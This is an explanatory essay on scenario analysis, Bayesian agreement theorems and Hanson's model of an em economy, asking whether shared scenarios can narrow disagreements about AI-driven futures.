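# Can scenario analysis and simulation of future digital societies resolve long-run disagreements?

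## Scenarios, simulations and disagreements about the long run

Scenario analysis means describing possible futures in enough detail to reason from them. Simulation means running a model of such a future forward to find out what its assumptions lead to. Companies, armies and climate researchers have used both for decades, mostly on questions where past data give little guidance. Some researchers now apply them to the harder case of societies in which AI systems or other digital minds do most of the work. They hope that people who disagree about such a future will judge it better, or at least disagree less, once they reason from the same description.

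Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Erdil thought full automation was as likely to come before 2040 as after. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over all AI research during 2027. Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

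The available evidence does not settle which of these views is right. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from the same month, the sceptics cite the rising cost of each unit of progress and OpenAI data in which AI automates only short stretches of research work. The other camp cites the evaluation organisation METR, which guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Even colleagues can disagree widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once recorded a conversation between Erdil and another member of its staff, whose dates for major milestones differed by factors of two or three.

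The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo was narrower than their dates suggest. Most of it was about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research so fast, on a roughly fixed stock of computers, that years of progress happen in months. Erdil put the probability at 10–20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge, and Patel found that they agreed on much more than expected.

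### Four terms

A *scenario* is a description of one possible future, detailed enough to reason from. For example, a scenario might describe how, in 2035, a company starts renting out a software worker that can do any job done at a computer, and specify the worker's price, the number of copies and how governments respond. A scenario may or may not include a probability.

"There is a 30% chance that such a worker is on sale by the end of 2035" is a *forecast*. "If it is on sale by then, there is a 60% chance that the world economy grows by more than 10% in some year before 2045" is a *conditional forecast*. A forecaster can make the second statement without predicting whether the worker will ever arrive, and nobody can score it if the worker never does.

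A *simulation* needs rules. If there are a million copies in 2035 and the number doubles every year, there will be about a billion by 2045. If it doubles every two years, there will be 32 million. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show which doubling time to believe.

Studies often combine these. Climate researchers feed emissions scenarios into simulations of the Earth system to see how it responds. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated the arrival of a technology for copying brains into computers, using assumptions about computing needs, funding, scanning and neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model runs many times, with randomly drawn values for whatever is uncertain. The result was a significant chance that the technology would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Because the forecast is conditional, someone who doubts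 the feasibility can accept the whole model and still expect the technology never to arrive.

### Digital minds and copyable workers

A *digital mind* is a computer system that has, or is supposed to have, a mind. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, used a stricter definition: any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. An *emulation*, or em, is a digital mind made by copying a particular human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the procedure as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. (They keep the word "simulation" for models that reproduce only some of a system's properties, a narrower use than the one above.)

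Human brain emulation remains remote. In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). It covers over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, some half a million times as many. A working emulation also needs more than a wiring map. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, describes a human emulation as likely a few decades away. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey mostly expected the first digital minds to be AI systems built by machine learning.

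For economic questions, subjective experience may matter less than the definitions suggest. A software worker could compete for the same jobs whether or not it had an inner life, so two people can disagree completely about machine consciousness and still make the same forecast of wages. The economically important property is that the worker can be copied. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* calls this "copyable human capital", and the economist Robin Hanson imagines a whole society built on it in *The Age of Em*.

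Past data are a poor guide here because they contain no example of a workforce that factories can produce. Raising and educating a human worker takes about two decades, and employers cannot order a million more when wages rise. All historical figures on growth, wages and investment come from economies under that limit. Statisticians can use them to estimate how output responds to more machines or a slowly growing workforce, but not how it would respond if workers could be manufactured. The past might still be informative if some other limit takes over. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, suggested to Patel in *What remains scarce after AGI?* that goods and services people value partly because a human is involved would stay scarce, since humans would. Past data cannot show how large that part of the economy could become.

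### How people build scenarios

The oldest format is a single narrative, one chain of events from the present to some later date. Herman Kahn brought scenarios into American military planning at the RAND Corporation, and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a recent example. Writing a narrative requires stating what causes what. But the probabilities of the steps multiply, so a story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only about a 35% chance of coming true in full.

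Companies took up scenarios to avoid relying on one official future. Pierre Wack's team at Royal Dutch Shell used them this way in the early 1970s, and the method spread to other companies after the oil shock of 1973. Planners in this tradition first separate what they regard as settled, such as the number of people already born, from what is both important and uncertain. In the common two-by-two version, they then choose two uncertainties and cross them. For the software worker, these might be how fast its abilities improve (fast or slow) and who owns the copies (a few firms or most households). The planners write a story for each of the four combinations and list early signs that would show which one is unfolding.

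Practitioners have disagreed from early on about whether such stories should carry probabilities. Those in the RAND tradition attached them, while those in Shell's mostly did not. But some guides in Shell's tradition advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal likelihood, which implies a rough forecast.

Shell's best-known success after the oil shock concerns the Soviet Union. In the 1980s its planners asked what could push energy prices down, and one answer was a Soviet collapse, after which European countries might drop their limits on Russian imports. The planners did not call this likely, but Shell still drilled fewer expensive wells and spent more on cutting extraction costs. In this story, a scenario changed a decision without anyone having to change their forecast much. It is weak evidence that the method works, because the account comes from people who practised it, and a firm that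 pioneers scenario planning may already have been good at planning.

A third technique, general morphological analysis, is meant to cover the possibilities systematically. The analyst lists the relevant factors and the options for each, forms every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) applies the technique to Earth's technosphere, the material side of human technology, a thousand years from now. The resulting scenarios are meant as examples of what astronomers might look for around other stars.

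One scenario study describes society by three factors: whether the economy has scarcity, whether one actor, a few, all or none hold political power, and whether social life is hierarchical or distributed. That gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. Five further factors describe technology, including where most of it is located and whether anyone plans its development, and these give 360 combinations. Together, the social and technological factors give 5,760 possible futures.

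Haqq-Misra and colleagues pruned the combinations by scoring each pair of features from 0 to 3 for consistency. Rule by a single actor does not fit a distributed society, for instance, so they dropped every combination containing both. The language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers corrected its errors by hand. For society they kept pairs scoring 2 or 3, and for technology only those scoring 3. This left 3 social combinations and 11 technological ones, or 33 pairings. They judged 16 of these culturally compatible and merged near-duplicates to reach ten scenarios, 0.17% of the original number. Four of the ten keep growing, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state and one alternates between growth and collapse.

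The method appeals to people in dispute because it records the score behind every exclusion. Someone who believes a planetary autocrat could rule over a distributed society knows which score to contest. But the choice of options already involves judgements. Imas's suggestion of abundance in most things and lasting scarcity in human company doesn't fit either of the two economic options very well. The analysis also assumes that humans have not died out, so a forecaster who expects AI to kill everyone will not find that future among the ten scenarios. Haqq-Misra and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Only one has growth rapid enough that it could lead to expansion between the stars, but that does not imply a 10% chance. They also accept that another team might describe different worlds from the same ten combinations.

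### Accuracy and convergence

A scenario exercise can succeed in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is *accuracy*, which is how close forecasts come to what happens, scored after the event. The other is *convergence*, which is a measured reduction in disagreement between people who started with different views.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The table gives the pair's average score before a scenario exercise and after each of three possible results.

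| Forecasts | Gap | Average score if the event happens | Average score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% (before) | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% and 80% | 40 points | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40% and 40% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the event happens, the pair who settle on 20% agree completely but are much less accurate than before, while the pair who both move up by 20 points have halved their average error but are still as far apart as they were.

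The last row can mislead anyone evaluating such exercises. Meeting halfway improves the average score whether or not the event happens, because squaring penalises large errors more than proportionately. Two people could get the same gain by meeting halfway without reading the scenario. To credit the scenario, a researcher has to compare the result with a plain average of their earlier forecasts.

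### Outcomes nobody can score yet

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040, when the methods and perhaps the forecasters will have changed and there will be only one history to check against. Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn whether they were right the next day and collect hundreds of results a year. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo can be tested unusually early because it concerns the years before 2029. If Erdil gives an intelligence explosion by then a 20% probability and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, its occurrence would favour Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Neither result would do much to change the mind of someone who started out confident.

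Meanwhile, forecasts keep changing. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away. The 2026 median of 2040 may refer to a somewhat different milestone, but if it covers at least as much, the date moved about 15 years earlier in less than two years. Within three months, Patel went from "at least the better part of a decade" to 2030 at the latest, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Both follow the subject closely, and both made large revisions toward earlier dates. It is not yet known whether the new forecasts are more accurate than the old ones.

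Researchers therefore measure other things. The easiest is the size of the disagreement, which they can record on the day of the exercise, but this shows only whether views have converged. They can also score questions that resolve soon. For example, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which anyone can check within about a year. Success on such questions is evidence of forecasting skill, but that skill may not extend to predicting the economy of the 2040s. The same doubt applies to superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, because they earned that record mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so.

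Caviola and Saad tried a way to assess forecasters without waiting for outcomes. They had participants forecast their peers' answers, then examined how accuracy at that task related to participants' predictions about digital minds. But predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting the future, and if a whole field is wrong, someone who forecasts its opinions accurately could still be badly wrong about what will happen.

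Another approach is to break a distant claim into parts that can be tested now. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the idea of a "falsifiable design" from the writer Nick Szabo. It requires anyone who proposes a speculative technology to list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. This suits brain emulation, where a laboratory can test how much detail a model neuron needs. The method is harder to apply to a society of emulations because no laboratory has one to study.

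The only direct way to score long-range forecasting is to check old forecasts whose dates have passed. Those forecasts covered population, energy and food in economies where people did the work, so even a good record would not show how well the same methods handle an economy whose workers can be copied.

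## When a shared scenario should produce agreement, in theory

Economists and statisticians have proved theorems about when ideal Bayesians must come to agree, even if no one has seen the outcome yet. An ideal Bayesian starts with a *prior*, the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence, and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. No real forecaster is this consistent. But each theorem rests on a few conditions, and a condition that fails in practice may explain why two people still disagree after reading the same scenario.

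### Exchanging estimates

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) contains the best-known result. If two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates must be equal. The estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their estimates and trust each other meet this condition.

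Aumann's illustration is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has seen several tosses, the exchange takes longer, because neither can tell at first how much evidence the other's number is based on. An estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or from three heads in four.

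The proof starts with the set of possibilities consistent with what the two people commonly know. Within that set, the first person might have received any of several pieces of private information, but all of them must lead to the same estimate, or the estimate would not be common knowledge. Averaging over all of them therefore gives that same estimate. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Both averages use the same prior over the same set of possibilities, so the two people's estimates are equal.

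Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as a card version of Aumann's counterexample shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's estimate is 1/2, as it would be for any card, and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Bob does not know that Ann knows his. He thinks the card might be the 3, in which case she would not know it.

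If they tell each other their estimates, the disagreement disappears. Bob says "1/3", which tells Ann that he has ruled out the 4. If the card were a 3, Ann would now drop to zero. She repeats "1/2" instead, so Bob learns that the card is low and also moves to 1/2. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each can receive only finitely many different pieces of information. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree.

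Four decades later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite series of announced probabilities could open a rational conversation. The only exception is a series in which one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people say 25% four times in total, and then both switch to 75%. So a debate that ends without agreement does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, even if the participants share a prior.

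Agreement also doesn't prove that people have used everything they know. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and each has to estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50% whatever they see. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although together they have enough information to know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are rare in their mathematical setting, where an exact estimate usually identifies the information behind it. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% reveals much less. This is one argument for having people exchange reasons as well as numbers, whether or not they use a scenario.

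In practice, the theorem means that another person's estimate is evidence. Cowen and Hanson, in a paper that Econlib (2015) excerpts, call it "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But this depends on the shared prior, the condition that long-run forecasters seem least likely to meet. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other still disagree, which might count against Harsanyi's view but does not refute it, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors in weighing the evidence. If the priors differ for reasons unrelated to information, exchanging estimates cannot remove that difference.

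### Sharing evidence

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied the opposite situation, in which two people start from different priors and then watch the same data arrive indefinitely. The two people's predictions of future data eventually merge, provided neither gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. In a 2012 lecture, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, the statistician Giovanni Parmigiani describes people who meet this condition as "not too opinionated".

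QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with computer code, simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching a coin that comes up heads 65% of the time. Before the first toss, the sceptic puts the chance of heads at 11% and the optimist at 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. (A related theorem guarantees merging for a coin with one fixed bias.) They disagree more about the coin's long-run behaviour, and their probabilities for at least one statement about it still differ by 23 points. Forecasters of a society of digital minds have far fewer than 600 comparable observations, so their priors will matter more.

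Even unlimited data may not produce agreement if people are slightly unsure what the data mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider two people who are almost certain how often a signal should appear if a hypothesis is true, but who leave a tiny probability that the signal is uninformative. Suppose the hypothesis is that AI will transform the economy, and the signal is a good monthly productivity figure. If the hypothesis is true, one person expects 70% of months to be good and the other expects 72%, each give or take half a percentage point. When 70% of months turn out to be good, the first person becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis. The second didn't expect that frequency whether the hypothesis was true or false, so they conclude that productivity figures are uninformative and return to their prior.

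If their priors are 1/3 and 2/3, they end up at least 1/3 apart, however many months they watch. Before they start, each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to. They come to agree on how many good months to expect in future, but never on whether good months show that AI is transforming the economy, which was the question they cared about.

Whether people end up agreeing depends on how unlikely they consider a frequency far from the expected one. If they consider it unlikely but not extremely so, even a vanishingly small doubt can be enough for lasting disagreement. If they consider it nearly impossible, as the bell curve implies, they still come to agree despite the doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the two people's beliefs can stay close for long periods before diverging because of finer details in the data. A measured convergence may therefore be temporary,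 even among people who make no mistakes.

The same piece of news can also immediately move two rational people's estimates further apart. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart give the example of an election with two candidates from each of two parties. One polling expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the other gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, and so lowers the estimate to 1/3. The second expert had rated the first party's nominee as the strongest of all four candidates, and so raises the estimate to 2/3. The gap between their estimates has doubled, although neither expert has made an error.

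News about AI could work the same way. Suppose a laboratory announces that AI now writes nearly all its code, but that its research is going no faster than before. A forecaster who had expected automated coding to speed up research would lower their odds of an intelligence explosion. Another forecaster, who had expected research to speed up only after the last bottleneck was gone, might raise their odds, because one fewer bottleneck remains.

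### Reasoning without new evidence

In all of these results, people learn something from each other or from the world. Unlike a coin toss or a productivity figure, a scenario is composed from what was already known, so an ideal Bayesian would learn nothing about the future from reading it, except what it reveals about the writer's information. If an engineer who builds data centres writes a scenario in which a new one takes six years, the six years are evidence, but the plot around them is not.

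Real forecasters can still have good reason to change their minds, because they have not worked out everything that follows from what they believe. Someone who expects 15% growth a year for twenty years has implicitly predicted an economy about 16 times as large. Many people who would accept that growth rate have never considered an economy of that size. A scenario that describes its power stations, mines and buyers makes them consider whether they believe in it. If they do not, they should lower the 15%, even though they have observed nothing new.

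Scenarios can also add possibilities that a forecaster had missed. The theorems assume that everyone has a complete list of what might happen, and nobody has such a list for 2050. A forecaster who has considered only rapid AI progress and no progress might read a scenario in which AI systems do most office work but regulators keep them out of medicine, construction and transport. The forecaster then has to give that future some probability, taken from the other two. The theorems do not specify how to do this, since Bayes' rule only redistributes probability over possibilities that were on the list from the start.

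Third, a shared scenario can expose an inconsistency in someone's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that by 2035 AI can do every job done at a computer, and later gives a 20% chance that by 2035 it can do every programming job. Programming jobs are done at a computer, so the second probability can't be lower than the first, and at least one of them is wrong. A scenario that puts both events on one timeline makes the inconsistency hard to miss. But logic doesn't determine which number to change. Two people who notice the same inconsistency could correct it in opposite directions, one to 20% for both events and the other to 30%, and end up further apart than they began.

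### Two forecasters and one scenario

To see how much agreement on a scenario can achieve, it helps to split a forecast into parts. List the possible scenarios so that they do not overlap and nothing is left out. The overall forecast is then the probability of each scenario times the outcome expected in it, added up over all of them:

expected growth = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × (growth expected in that scenario)

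Suppose two forecasters, A and B, are predicting average annual economic growth in the 2040s and consider two scenarios, rapid AI progress and everything else. A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 4% growth. B gives it a 50% chance and expects 15%. Both expect 2% otherwise. A's forecast is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2%, and B's is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5%. The table shows how the gap between their forecasts changes if they meet halfway on the chance of rapid progress, on the growth it would bring, or on both.

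| What A and B agree on | A's forecast | B's forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% | 8.5% | 6.3 |
| A 30% chance of rapid progress | 2.6% | 5.9% | 3.3 |
| 9.5% growth if it happens | 2.75% | 5.75% | 3.0 |
| Both | 4.25% | 4.25% | 0 |

The two differences contribute about equally here, so settling either one removes only about half of the gap. If a researcher told A and B to assume rapid progress and then asked about growth, their answers would be 11 points apart, much more than the 6.3 points between their overall forecasts. The shared assumption removes their disagreement about the scenario's probability, but it also removes the 2% on which they agreed. Surveys are needed to measure how much real disagreement remains within a scenario.

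The remaining gap also depends on which probability of rapid progress A and B agree on, because their forecasts then differ by that probability times 11 points. The gap shrinks to 1.1 points if B adopts A's 10%, but only to 5.5 if A adopts B's 50%. If a persuasive scenario convinces both that rapid progress is 80% likely, A's growth forecast becomes 3.6% and B's 12.4%. That 8.8-point gap is wider than the one they had before they agreed on the probability.

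### Facts, models, priors and values

Some disagreements are about facts, such as how much AI is speeding up research at the leading laboratories today. A scenario can show whether such a fact matters to a forecast, though it cannot supply the missing measurement. If A and B both find that their growth forecasts would hardly change whatever the answer, they can stop arguing about it. If the answer would greatly change at least one side's forecast, the question is a *crux*, and they can collect the data to answer it.

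In the example, A's 4% and B's 15% probably reflect different *causal models*, or beliefs about what causes what. A might think that human approval, physical construction and scarce materials would hold the economy back however cheap software workers became. B might think that the workers would soon find ways around all three. A scenario is best suited to such disagreements because both people have to say at which step of the story they disagree. It may also correct a mistake, such as a forgotten input. If both models are coherent, though, the scenario only locates the disagreement, and the work by Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that later data may not resolve it either if the two people interpret those data differently.

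Differences in *priors* are harder for a scenario to resolve. A may start from two centuries in which growth in the richest countries stayed within a narrow range, and treat any forecast far outside it as almost certainly wrong. B may start from the much longer record, in which growth sped up enormously with industrialisation, and see another acceleration as an ordinary possibility. Both know all these figures. A scenario can change one of their minds by revealing an inconsistency or an overlooked possibility, as above, but otherwise it gives A no reason to start from B's comparison. Aumann similarly argued that methods for reconciling experts' probabilities make sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the experts' priors are "innately" different.

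The fourth source of disagreement is *values or definitions*, which people may argue about even when they expect the same future. Suppose emulations raise total output a hundredfold while the number of minds, human and digital, rises a thousandfold. Output per mind falls by nine-tenths, but output per person soars if only humans count as population. One forecaster could call this an unprecedented boom and another a collapse in living standards, even if they agree on everything that would happen. A detailed scenario can quickly clear up the disagreement over definitions, because both forecasters can look at the same described world and see that they differ only over a word. It cannot settle whether the digital minds ought to count, or whether that world would be a good one.

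Most real disputes mix these sources. People also have different evidence about each part, so a forecaster may attribute a factual disagreement to the other side's values. Breaking the forecast into scenarios at least separates arguments about how likely a future is from arguments about what it would be like.

### Why detail convinces

Adding the detail people need to reason from a scenario makes it less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, because every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI takes over programming, this speeds up AI research, the improved AI designs cheap robots, governments let the robots into most industries, and growth passes 10% a year. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance, by the same multiplication as for the ten-step narrative earlier. A reader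 who finds every step plausible may finish the story convinced, although it is about twice as likely to fail somewhere as to come true in full.

Such readers include professionals. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a July 1982 survey of 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension, but the second group's average was more than three times the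 first's. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. In that case, the scenario did what a good scenario should, and 0.14% was too low. That explanation does not work when the same person compares the two statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option was wrongly chosen by 58%. When the man over 55 was a different person, so that his age could not help explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

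The causal link seems to account for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people read a cause followed by an effect, they judge how likely the effect would be *given* the cause, and this higher number raises their estimate for the two together. The reader of a scenario about rapid progress thinks about how much growth the progress would bring and pays too little attention to how likely the progress was in the first place. The essay *Burdensome Details* warns that futurists can exploit this, intentionally or not, by surrounding a few strong claims with many unsupported ones. It also expresses doubt that people who avoid the error when both statements are side by side have learned to avoid it in general, which matters because a published scenario rarely includes its bare conclusion for comparison.

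Tversky and Kahneman point to a related bias in favour of outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The five-step story succeeds only if every step happens, and there is a 67% chance that at least one doesn't. None of the five possible failures would make as good a story, so someone who judges by stories alone will tend to overrate the plan and underrate the mishaps that could stop it.

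Even so, they thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. The five-step story sets a lower bound, because growth could also pass 10% without cheap robots, or without AI at all. Anyone who accepts 80% for each of the five steps therefore has to give growth above 10% a probability of at least 33%. A critic who rejects that conclusion merely because the story is specific is also making a mistake. To get below 33%, the critic has to say which of the five steps is less likely than 80%.

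## Modelled economies of digital minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the fullest attempt to work out an economy of digital minds. It covers wages, city cooling, law, religion, romance between copies and much else, but its economic core is short enough to check with a little algebra. Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan argued about the book publicly and at length. Caplan granted the technology for the sake of argument but still rejected most of Hanson's conclusions about its effects.

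### Hanson's method

Hanson assumes one disruptive technology, cheap brain emulation, and applies standard results from physics, economics, psychology and other fields to work out what would follow. In the book's *Introduction*, he says he tries not to be creative or contrarian, apart from asking such an unusual question in such detail. He chooses the most likely option when one looks clearly ahead, and tends to choose the easiest to analyse when several look about equally likely. He assumes that present habits nobody can explain, such as swearing, will continue among emulations.

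This produces a single baseline, unlike the sets of contrasting stories that Shell's planners wrote. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Hanson says he focuses "first on expectations, rather than on hopes or fears", because it is hard to say which way to push the future without knowing where it would go by itself. He describes the new era once it has settled down and mostly leaves out the transition, as he told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. A settled economy is easier to analyse, but many current disputes, including the one between Erdil and Kokotajlo, are about the transition.

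Hanson puts the chance of his exact baseline scenario at "much less than one in a thousand", in a passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because many other futures would resemble the baseline closely enough for the analysis to help. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. Taken at face value, the two figures suggest that he gave the assumptions roughly a one-in-three chance. These forecasts would be hard to score, since people could disagree about whether the book had usefully informed anything.

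He also knows that detail can persuade people without being evidence. He told Fitch that the book's details rarely depend on one another, so a reader can reject its predictions about swearing and still accept those about wages. This argument works for the cultural details, but it is weaker for the economic conclusions, which depend on several premises all being true.

Ems have to be cheap to copy and run, and hard enough to redesign that they keep human minds and habits. Markets have to be competitive, and governments too poorly coordinated to restrict copying. Ems also have to arrive while other AI is still less than halfway to human abilities, or there would be little demand for em workers.

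That last premise already looks doubtful, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. The growth argument holds without it, because it requires only that workers can be copied. Hanson's conclusions about em friendship and religion are less secure, because they assume that the workers have human minds.

### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Suppose an em lawyer earns $100,000 a year, and the hardware, power and cooling cost $10,000. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $90,000, so firms keep adding copies until a lawyer's pay barely covers the cost of running a copy. The supply of human workers cannot expand like this, and people in rich countries have responded to wealth by having fewer children.

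A popular em could charge more if it had no rivals. Hanson estimates that this pricing power mostly disappears once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Almost all wages would then be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware rental and utilities. An em could refuse to make copies on these terms, but that would not raise wages much if others accepted.

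These ems are poor in that they have to work at least half of their waking hours to pay for their hardware, but they live mostly in comfortable virtual reality without hunger or illness. Few humans can earn a wage in competition with them. However, humans start out owning everything, so their total wealth grows very fast even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Hanson expects humans with no assets and no support from family, charity or government to starve.

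### An economy that builds its own workers

The growth result follows from the same copying. Let *K* be all the capital in an economy, *K_m* the part that consists of machines and buildings, and *L* the number of workers. If building a worker costs *c*, then *K* = *K_m* + *cL*. Suppose output is

Y = K_m^0.3 × L^0.7

and that society saves a share *s* = 0.2 of its output, while a share *δ* = 0.05 of its capital wears out each year. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

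If the workers are human, *L* is nearly fixed. Each additional machine then adds less output than the one before, because there is nobody new to operate it. Output per unit of capital falls until it reaches 0.25, where saving just replaces the capital that wears out. After that, the economy grows only if its technology improves or its population grows.

If firms can build workers, the best split is 30% of capital in machines and 70% in workers, matching the two exponents. Substituting these into the equation gives

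Y = 0.3^0.3 × (0.7/c)^0.7 × K ≈ 0.54 × c^−0.7 × K

Output is now proportional to capital. Twice as much capital means twice as many machines *and* twice as many workers, so the additional machines never stand idle. Economists call this an AK model. Capital grows by what society saves, less what wears out, and output grows at the same rate:

growth = s(Y/K) − δ

At *c* = 1, a new worker costs as much as one worker with one unit of machinery produces in a year. Output per unit of capital is then 0.54, and growth is 0.2 × 0.54 − 0.05, or about 6% a year. At *c* = 0.1, a new worker costs about five weeks of that worker's output. Output per unit of capital rises to 2.72, and growth rises to about 49% a year.

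Competition sets the wage at the return on the capital tied up in a worker, which is *c* × *Y/K*. When *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, the wage falls by half. Low wages and fast growth therefore have the same cause. A human who does the same job gets the same low wage, while a human who owns capital grows richer at the rate of the whole economy. (Wages do not fall in every such model. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production could raise or lower them, depending partly on natural resources.)

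The table shows the results under different assumptions. Growth is a continuously compounded rate, and the wage at *c* = 1 is set to 100.

| Cost of a worker (c) | Share saved (s) | Growth a year | Doubling time | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 12 years | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 49% | 17 months | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% | 3 years | 50 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 268% | 3 months | 25 |
| 0.002 | 20% | 836% | 1 month | 16 |

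Growth is as fast as Hanson's baseline only in the last row, where a new worker costs about 18 hours' worth of output. If society reinvested everything it produced, it could grow that fast even if a worker cost about a week's output. So copyable workers are enough to speed up growth, but for the economy to double every month, workers must also be very cheap or saving very high, and factories must be able to turn the savings into hardware almost immediately.

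### Where the monthly doubling comes from

Hanson gets the one-month figure from two other arguments, one of which is about how quickly factories could duplicate themselves. One existing 3D printer can print about half of its own components in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, in about five weeks. These estimates cover only the printer, not the mines, power stations and building permits that a growing economy of such machines would need.

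The other argument compares growth rates across past eras. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold the first time and 67-fold the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson had already written in a 2000 paper, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, that for anyone who takes this pattern seriously it "seems hard to escape the conclusion" that such a change could come within a century. But the pattern consists of only two jumps, and Hanson calls the regularities poorly understood.

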